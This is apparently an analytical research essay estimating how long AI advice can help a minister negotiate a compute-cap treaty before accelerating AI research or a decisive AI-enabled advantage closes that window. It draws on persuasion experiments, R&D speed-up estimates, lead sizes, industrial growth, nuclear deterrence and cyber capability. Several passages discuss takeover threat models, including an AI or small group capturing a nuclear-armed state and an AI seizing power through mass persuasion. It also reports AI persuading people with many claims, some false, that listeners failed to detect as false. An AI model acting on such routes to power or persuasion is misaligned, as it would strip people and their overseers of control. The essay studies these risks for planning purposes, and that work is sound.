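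A minister could have the same difficulty. If an advisor lists forty risks of a treaty, including the one that matters, the list helps her only if she can pick that one out. But a human expert working alongside the agents might have picked out what mattered, and the paper describes the literature reviews as impressive. The agents' failure to complete a project alone therefore doesn't show that AI is a poor advisor. It is stronger evidence that AI was not yet ready to take over research from humans.

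Two papers are also a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures are less likely to be peculiar to one model. They plan further runs with newer models. Even if those models do better, success at research would be only indirect evidence about the quality of AI advice on treaties, because there are reasons to expect advice to lag behind research skill.

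### Why being convinced is a poor test

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons not to judge AI advice by asking the minister whether she found it convincing, though that would be much quicker. In the paper's experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people 8.3 points towards the position. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

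AI also outperformed professional fundraisers. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the fundraisers.

AI's lead seems to come mainly from volume. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human speed and length, its lead over the debaters disappeared, though the debaters had also had extra coaching by then. The AI's checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

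Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade people of a position and measured how far their opinions moved. Good advice has a different aim, and it should make the minister less certain when the evidence is weak. A system that gives her a large number of claims could make her more confident but no better informed. Knowing the subject protects her only a little, since AI out-persuaded humans by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less.

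Five to ten months later, the shift that AI had produced had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were volunteers in an online study, and a minister whose staff argue back may be harder to persuade. But if she signs a treaty the same day she talks to the AI, it makes little difference that she would have changed her mind months later. Her staff would do better to judge the advisor by whether its past forecasts came true and its claims held up when checked than by how persuasive she finds it.

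### The opening date under each test

The evidence supports these dates for the opening of the window:

| Test | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Passed by the best specialised systems, on questions that settle within months | Summer 2026 |
| Decision | Arguably passed, on medical questions with known answers and without a randomised control group | August 2026 |
| Strategy | Not shown | None yet |

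The dates mark when evidence appeared, so the abilities may be older. The model behind CORA came out in 2025, and physicians could perhaps have had similar help then. Strategy has no date, so AI may already give useful strategic advice that nobody has been able to verify, or it may be years from doing so. In the formula for the window, D1 for the minister's short-range forecasts can therefore start in the summer of 2026, but D1 for her decision on the treaty still needs an assumed starting date.

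## Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

The window may already be open for the minister's short-range forecasts, so its length depends partly on how fast AI is improving now. The formula represents this with s1, the speed-up before AI research is fully automated. By late 2026, two AI companies and an outside evaluator had published measurements that help estimate s1.

If software drives the takeoff, AI should improve faster than expected from growth in computing power and research staff alone. If hardware limits the pace, AI may write most of the code at leading companies while overall progress stays close to its old rate.

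*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback in AI self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. The number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next. At 1.1, for example, the effect would be a third larger after three generations, and at 0.9 about a quarter smaller. A year or two of noisy data might not separate these cases, so AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be fast for other reasons.

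### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That was the share for August, and Anthropic put February's at under 1 per cent. Claude leads this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, so these shares would be too high if the models overrate Claude's part.

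OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a similar change that month. Until June, OpenAI's AI agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

But an agent that runs for eight hours doesn't necessarily do a researcher's day of work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. High-level planning is still a minimal part of the agents' output. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI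 began counting in January 2025, but they also had many more chips to run them on.

Some signs suggest that AI is also getting better at planning research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

### From more code to more research

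More code doesn't speed up research while it waits for review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude was producing so much code for people to check.

Anthropic's staff still merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues from this that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could do only twice as much of the other work, so they could use only twice as much code. The eightfold increase suggests that the proportions aren't fixed. If code and other work instead contribute equally and can partly replace each other, eight times the code with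 the same amount of other work multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful. AI may write longer code for the same job, and when code takes little effort to produce, people write programs they otherwise wouldn't. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

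Surveys don't settle whether AI is already speeding up AI research. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median answers were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were so large. METR (2026) also reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

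### What has happened to the pace

Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the clearest sign of an acceleration would be benchmark results that curve upwards. Researchers usually look for this in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise faster in early 2024. Coding agents can't explain that change, because Anthropic didn't release its own, Claude Code, until February 2025.

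Public models have improved fairly steadily since then. In Epoch's September 2026 data, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At the start of September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model's ability to accelerate internal research as "in line with current trends".

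People drew opposite conclusions from this period. The writer Ramez Naam asked "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In an essay urging companies to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported OpenAI's figures alongside a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warning of the dangers of accelerating progress.

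Pachocki then joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark and others in a September paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. According to the magazine Exame, the paper cites tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could automate research projects that last months. These extrapolations could be right even if Naam was also right that little had changed so far.

The strongest evidence against a steady pace appeared in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. METR's staff examined test results for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that Anthropic's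 models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The rate is measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The result also depends on when the new trend is assumed to start. When Anthropic fitted its index up to Mythos Preview in the spring, it found that the pace had risen 1.86-fold if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6, though the second figure depended on about two months of progress.

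METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR didn't think these could explain how long it had lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, and a smaller share in late 2025.

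Outsiders can't properly check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its confidence about compute concerns the chips used for training, which are a separate input from the chips used for experiments and for running AI agents. A company that gives its researchers more of these other chips will probably make faster progress too.

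### Why the public index could miss it

METR's estimate and the steady public index can both be right. METR's data include three internal models that are better than any available to the public. Suppose a company has improved its models at twice the old pace for a year, but now takes six months longer to release them. Its public scores would still match the old trend. A company can also improve unusually fast while it catches up with its rivals, without making the industry's best score rise any faster. METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it adds other companies' models, which is consistent with this kind of catching up.

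The length of the window depends a good deal on which of these figures is used. If full automation of AI research is three years away at the pace before October 2025, it is 19 months away at 1.9 times that pace and 26 months away at 1.4 times. A speedup at one company is enough to bring the date forward if that company gets there first, so the lower figure isn't necessarily the safer one to plan with.

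The estimate is also some evidence against the strictest hardware view. If AI causes 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Software has recently supplied only about half of all progress, so software research would have to be going about 2.4 times as fast. An elasticity of 0.5 between labour and compute, with equal weights, allows software research to go at most twice as fast. But a speed-up near the bottom of METR's range, or a smaller contribution from AI, would be consistent with that limit.

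Mowshowitz (2026) goes much further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. One change of slope at one company is weak evidence for that date, because a one-off doubling would so far look the same as the start of a runaway acceleration.

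### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI alone would keep raising the pace of progress, even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed the same. They calculate how much each gain in AI capability would have to help research for this to happen.

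Suppose AI software becomes twice as efficient. By their estimate, this raises the Epoch index by about 4.5 points. With r at about 1, the next doubling needs twice as much work as the last, so finishing it in the same time takes twice the research effort. For the 4.5-point gain to supply that increase, each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. If each point raises it by more, progress accelerates.

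To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15 per cent.

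Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also depends on chips. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest points probably contribute more than the first. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is still below the threshold but seems to be getting stronger, and that it could pass the threshold soon.

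METR's report allows a rough update. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. That doubling would meet the threshold if the newer model were at most 4.5 points better, which is about eight weeks of progress at METR's estimate of roughly 30 points a year for Anthropic. If the two models were three months of progress apart, the gain would again be about 9 per cent a point. The productivity figures came from interviews and informal polls on Slack, so they can neither show that the feedback has strengthened nor rule it out.

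A loop that passes the threshold may also fall back below it. Suppose two steps in training each use half the chips. If AI cuts the first step's use to almost nothing, training needs about half as many chips as before, and any further saving has to come from the second step. If AI can't improve that step, the acceleration ends. Other improvements have a fixed limit. For example, software that already gets half the theoretical performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary accelerations like these, because AI is likely to be much better at some parts of the work than at others.

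They also think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for narrow skills, such as coding and mathematics, than for broad ones. METR's evidence is also weighted toward narrow skills because, as Lorica notes, much of it comes from tasks with clear answers. AI's research ability would then get further ahead of its ability to advise, which would leave the minister less time for the treaty decision.

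### Why slow gains could still turn into fast ones

A steady pace so far is weak evidence about what happens when AI can do nearly all the research, because until then the work left to people limits the pace. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74 per cent as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 50 per cent it would go twice as fast, at 80 per cent five times, and at 95 per cent twenty times. So a rise from almost nothing to a quarter of the work could be hard to detect in a noisy index, and most of the speed-up would come from automating the last few tasks.

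The figure of 1.35 is only an illustration, because Anthropic's 26 per cent isn't a share of working time that AI has eliminated. The same arithmetic also explains how a company could be surprised by an acceleration in research. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate the work. In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

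The main bottleneck in research may shift from people to something else. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and thinks compute may matter more as other constraints ease. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it was judging only one company over a short period.

### The measurement that would separate the two views

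A single measurement of the pace of AI research can't distinguish a one-off gain from a self-sustaining acceleration. That requires tracking how the speed-up changes over several generations of models, including unreleased ones, after allowing for growth in staff and in all the chips used for research. If a software-driven takeoff is under way, each generation should raise the pace further, say from twice the old rate to three times and then five, even if staff and chips grow no faster than before. If hardware is the limit, the speed-up should flatten as AI takes over more of the work, and after that only a faster supply of chips would raise it.

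Public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, as Anthropic itself wrote in June. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on what companies spend on running AI for research. Without that figure, a minister who saw the pace double again in 2027 couldn't tell whether AI had become a better researcher or the company had bought more chips to run it.

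## When superior AI becomes a decisive advantage

A company whose AI improves twice as fast as its rivals' gains power over others only after two further steps. Its AI must become better than everyone else's by a wide enough margin, and then the company, its government or the AI itself must use that lead to gain weapons, wealth or control of institutions. When the window closes therefore depends on how large a lead is needed, how large leads actually are, and how long it takes to build power in the physical world.

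### How large a lead has to be

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive even if AI progressed gradually. He started from Christiano's view that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country with a 30-year lead in the industrial era could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he expected that the Germany of 1939 would have beaten the whole world of 1910. Thirty years of progress would take three years at 10 times the speed and 0.3 years, or just under four months, at 100 times.

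No country got that far ahead during the Industrial Revolution, which Kokotajlo attributed to leaks. England tried to keep its machines secret, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. An AI company has far fewer people to watch and needs to keep its secrets for only a few years. It could also use everything its rivals publish while publishing nothing itself, so it would always have more ideas to work with than any rival, even if the rest of the world combined made discoveries faster.

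Christiano replied that a company that refuses to sell its technology gives up the income it needs to buy chips and other companies' technology, so it would fall behind companies that trade. But he accepted that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

Kokotajlo then found a different flaw himself. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he compares two companies to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches every point three seconds after the first. This represents companies that all keep their ideas secret. If the leader instead makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows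 slightly, but the time between them shrinks sharply.

For a company that produces only a small share of all progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive and that such leads are reasonably common, but he no longer claims that a company could probably hold one for several years just by hoarding its ideas. He makes an exception for very uneven progress, and thinks that one corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. He also agreed with a reader that spying and leaks may not speed up as much as AI research does, which would make it easier to keep secrets for long enough to matter.

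The 30-year figure is a guess. One critic of the original argument replied that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel and munitions in 1910, because the industry of the time could not have supplied it. Another reader suggested an upper limit on the lead an AI would need. An AI that controlled more than half of the world's economic output could probably take over by ordinary military force, so an AI with a smaller lead would have to rely on something less proven, such as mass persuasion.

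### How large leads are now

The leading American companies' public models are close in capability. In scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The best score was rising by 14 points a year, which put OpenAI two to three months ahead of Google and Anthropic and less than four months ahead of Meta. The scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order isn't certain. Leads between the companies' internal models may be larger, since METR found that Anthropic had three internal models better than any publicly available model.

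Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so a rival need not be further behind than the best of them. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026.

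These figures depend heavily on the method. Epoch also gives the four-month gap as 8 points, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that this is partly because companies release models in steps and two models rarely have exactly the same score. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November, so Kimi was more than eight months behind when compared with GPT-5 and five when compared with Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of benchmarks also matters. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests, compared with private ones, understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

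Stanford's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). But a small percentage lead can represent months of progress. On Epoch's index, 8 points is about 5 per cent of the leader's score and more than half a year of progress.

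Most of these leads fall in the lower half of Kokotajlo's range. They would be decisive only if technology overall were advancing at about 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, which it isn't. At ten times the Industrial Revolution's pace, a lead would have to last three years to be decisive, and no published estimate of the gap is close to that long.

### What acceleration does to a lead

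If AI progress speeds up, a four-month lead could become much more valuable or almost worthless. This table shows the two extremes, with capability measured in months of progress at the recent pace.

| Pace of AI progress, relative to the recent pace | Capability gap if the rival stays four months behind | Time gap if the capability gap stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months' worth | 4 months |
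| 4 | 16 months' worth | 1 month |
| 10 | 40 months' worth | 12 days |

The middle column assumes that the rival makes every discovery itself, four months after the leader. At four times the recent pace, the leader would be almost 19 index points ahead, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 and its o3 reasoning model. The last column assumes that both companies rely mainly on shared research, so the leader's few secrets keep it ahead for less and less time.

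Companies currently publish some of their research and sell access to their best models, which gives rivals something to copy. If the leaders stopped doing either, the world would move towards the middle column. The gap could also widen in both senses at once if the leader's AI sped up its research while rivals continued at the old pace. A company that improved at 1.9 times the old rate, METR's estimate for Anthropic, would gain about 11 months' worth of progress each year on a rival that hadn't accelerated. Whether the leader could keep this up depends on how soon the rival gets AI good enough to speed up its own research. That may not take long, since open models are only months behind.

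### How long physical power takes to build

An AI that can design a better weapon still needs people or machines to make it. Robots are the obvious way to expand production beyond the human workforce, but there are few of them. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely by type. Production can't grow much faster at first because new factories have to open. The current supply of reducers, a precision part, would limit humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, which is 30 times present output. Reaching that limit would take about 15 years if production doubled every three years. Epoch expects suppliers to raise the limit as demand grows.

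AI and robots that can do all the work of building more factories and robots could make production grow much faster, which Forethought calls an industrial explosion. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, the physicist Damon Binder uses the flows of goods between industries to estimate that an economy with free labour could double roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He does not consider scarce raw materials a hard limit, and he thinks competition would make it difficult for any country to hold back.

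Suppose a country with a quarter of world output doubles its economy every year while the rest of the world stands still. It overtakes all the others combined after 19 months and has ten times their output after almost five years. But if the others begin to grow equally fast one year later, its output only rises from one third to two thirds of theirs combined and stays there.

In general, a head start multiplies the leader's output relative to the follower's by 2^(lead/doubling time). The next table applies this formula to two countries that start out equal and grow along the same path, with one starting later than the other.

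| Time the economy takes to double | Advantage from a 4-month lead | From a 7-month lead | From a 1-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times | about 4,100 times |

At Binder's rate, today's leads in AI would bring only a modest advantage in production. The same leads would become overwhelming if the economy could double within weeks, a possibility that Tom Davidson and William MacAskill discuss in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. They divide the industrial explosion into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without people, and finally factories build things atom by atom. The extreme growth rates come in the later phases, so a country would have to get through the slower ones before a lead of a few months could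 become decisive in this way.

The first phase could still shorten the physical lag, L in the formula for the window, because AI could tell people in existing factories what to make and how to make it, without any new robots. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial race that follows. If so, when the window closes might depend more on who can build factories quickly than on who has the best model.

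### Nuclear weapons as an obstacle

A state with the strongest economy and army might still be unable to impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival. A state has a secure second strike if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued that this ability limits what superior AI can achieve. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's, and together with South Korea it has a thousandfold advantage over North Korea, but it can't make either country give up something its leaders consider vital.

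To remove that protection, an attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons, stop the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles. Each is hard, and partial success may be useless, since a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a rival has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. If the chance for each launcher were 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all would rise to 90 per cent, which still leaves a one in ten chance of retaliation.

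The attacker also could not rehearse a first strike against real submarines, as Winter-Levy points out, and Lalwani doubts that a president would stake the country on an AI system's assessment that it had found every Chinese weapon. The defender can add to this doubt with cheap measures such as decoys, netting over roads and faster launchers, which don't require equally advanced AI. British submarine commanders may still have instructions from the prime minister in a sealed letter if the order to retaliate never arrives. Missile defence also favours the side firing the missiles. Winter-Levy cites discussion of a $3.5 trillion American system that, after 20 years, might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

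Lalwani and Winter-Levy are much less confident about a fast takeoff. They compare how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly other states adapt. If other states adapt more slowly, there will be periods when a nuclear force is vulnerable. For example, during parts of the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines unusually well because the Soviet navy was slow to adjust. With AI, rivals might not notice that such a period had begun. They would see missile defences being built, but might not see that AI had become much better at analysing intelligence the United States already collects.

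Texas National Security Review's *Strategic Stability in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026) raises the possibility that AI, cyber and hypersonic weapons could threaten second-strike forces, and warns that shorter decision times and bad data could cause an unintended war. An attacker may also not need to destroy all of a rival's weapons to gain a decisive advantage. Many academics think destroying 90 per cent of them would make little difference, because the remainder would still be catastrophic. But American policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, and a leader who thinks losing two cities is very different from losing 20 might act, or threaten to, with a capability much less certain to succeed.

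Deterrence probably delays the date when one state could dominate all the others. It offers less protection against an AI or a small group that takes over a nuclear-armed state from within, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of a corporation that captures the American government. The other nuclear powers could still resist, so this wouldn't be complete world domination, but the people of the captured state would already have lost their say. Attempts to preserve deterrence also bring dangers. If governments respond to better surveillance by letting lower-ranking officers launch weapons, an accident becomes more likely.

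### If adoption takes decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because new methods have to become products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until, decades later, they redesigned their factories around them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill people. They also distinguish capability from power. However well a system performs in tests, it can change the world only as far as people give it access to money, machines and decisions. People can withhold that access or monitor how the system uses it.

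The argument is strongest when leads are as small as they are now. If a country needs 20 years to reorganise its army and economy around a new generation of AI, and its main rival gets equally good AI after seven months, the rival catches up in the first 3 per cent of that time. Both countries then spend the next two decades learning to use similar systems. On this view, superior capability by itself never becomes decisive, because rivals match it long before anyone can fully exploit it.

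One reply is that a decisive advantage depends on the fastest user, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe the average one. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is ready, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. If one army adopts AI in five years and most others take 20, their slowness increases the first army's advantage. The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that individuals also adopt AI much faster than their institutions do, as with doctors and lawyers who already consult chatbots at work. Very capable AI might also speed up adoption by training staff and redesigning procedures.

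Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained humans at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting results of 2026 fit this so far, since the best systems have only matched the best humans. The persuasion results fit less well, because AI changed political opinions more than champion debaters did. But changing an opinion in an online study for a small payment is very different from persuading a general to join a coup.

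Lalwani and Winter-Levy agree with part of the argument. Even if a breakthrough came overnight, they expect armed forces would need much longer to test it and change their doctrine. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect a long physical lag where an advantage depends on armies or whole industries, but a weaker one where a few people with computers could act alone.

### Superiority in cyber attack alone

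Cyberattacks are the clearest example of an advantage that needs few people and no new factories. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. It had first treated a new model as reaching High, the level below, only that February. OpenAI limits Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

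The designation is a company's judgement about the risk of severe harm and doesn't mean anyone with full access to Astra could dominate the world. Winter-Levy says states that have used cyber operations to coerce nuclear powers have an extremely mixed record, "to put it very generously". He thinks a cyber attack on a nuclear command system might at most delay retaliation while the attacker dealt with the weapons themselves. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, and nobody knows yet which side will gain more.

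Such a capability can end the time available for some decisions but not for others. Britain's AI Security Institute treats the period before open models catch up with closed ones as time for defenders with the best closed systems to strengthen their networks. Afterwards, anyone may be able to use similar capabilities without the same safeguards, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

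That time appears to have shortened. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found in 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability, down from six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for the best open model, GLM-5.3. If open models trail Astra by the four to seven months AISI found, people will be able to download one with comparable cyber skills between January and April 2027. It may take longer, because a lag measured on earlier models may not hold for an unusually large jump.

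This could matter to the minister well before any state or AI gains a decisive advantage. Her advisor is useful only while she can trust what it reads and writes. If intruders could get into the ministry's network and change either without her staff noticing, she would have to decide on the treaty without the advisor. Her staff may therefore have only until early 2027 to secure the network, even if the rest of the window lasts for years.

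## What the interval allows, and whether it can be lengthened

A company can double its AI workforce by doubling the chips that run it. But adding chips won't bring an election forward or give two governments a longer record of keeping their promises to each other. What people can do during the window therefore depends heavily on which of their tasks need human time. People also have some control over the window's length, because they can work to get useful advice sooner and can slow the development of more dangerous AI.

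### Which parts of a treaty AI can speed up

The minister's treaty to cap computing power shows the difference. The durations in this table are invented, except for the first figure for monitoring devices. That figure is the midpoint of the one to two years given in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a contributor to a plan for such a treaty.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | Why it still takes time |
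|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse the rival's programme | 6 months | 2 weeks | Officials have to read and question the analysis |
| Draft the text and inspection plan | 6 months | 1 month | Ministries have to agree on a position |
| Negotiate | 12 months | 6 months | Each side has to consult its leaders |
| Ratify | 9 months | 9 months | Parliaments have to debate and vote |
| Develop monitoring devices | 18 months | 9 months | Engineers have to build them and try to cheat them |
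| Find the chips and install the devices | 12 months | 9 months | Inspectors have to visit data centres |

If engineers develop the devices while diplomats negotiate and parliaments ratify, the process takes 45 months without AI and a little over 25 with it. Doing the analysis and drafting instantly would save only another six weeks.

Trust in the advisor also takes time to build. Even if the advisor does well on questions whose answers are already known, the minister has to wait a year to see how well it forecasts events a year ahead.

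The speed of human thought is a similar limit. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says that AIs thinking at 100 times human speed would not produce centuries of social progress in a year, because people would still think at their usual speed. He expects the pace of progress to fall somewhere between the human and AI speeds, since people would be talking to AI assistants all the time.

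### What people can leave for later

If some steps take years no matter what AI can do, people may have to start them before the advisors are ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a sceptic who thinks this is unnecessary because people need to prepare only for alignment. The sceptic argues that if superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and the other problems won't matter, and if it is aligned, people can use it to solve them.

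In their paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, more money for finding new drugs by hand may do little good if AI will soon search much faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

But some dangers come before AI can help with them. A group of people might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. Superintelligence could not easily undo this later, because those people would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to arrive earlier than that of AI taking over by itself, since an AI-driven takeover is easier with help from people who already have power.

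Other problems arise late but are easier to prevent early. Governments are already setting rules on autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later. Major new agreements on outer space are likely by around 2027, and the last significant one lasted almost 60 years with little change. Political leaders usually hold office for years, so the same people may be in charge throughout the window. If a country votes every four years, a one-year window that starts at a random time has a one-in-four chance of including an election.

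Uncertainty about who will win can make agreement easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising, before either has superintelligence, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A state would probably prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything, but it loses this reason to share once it has won.

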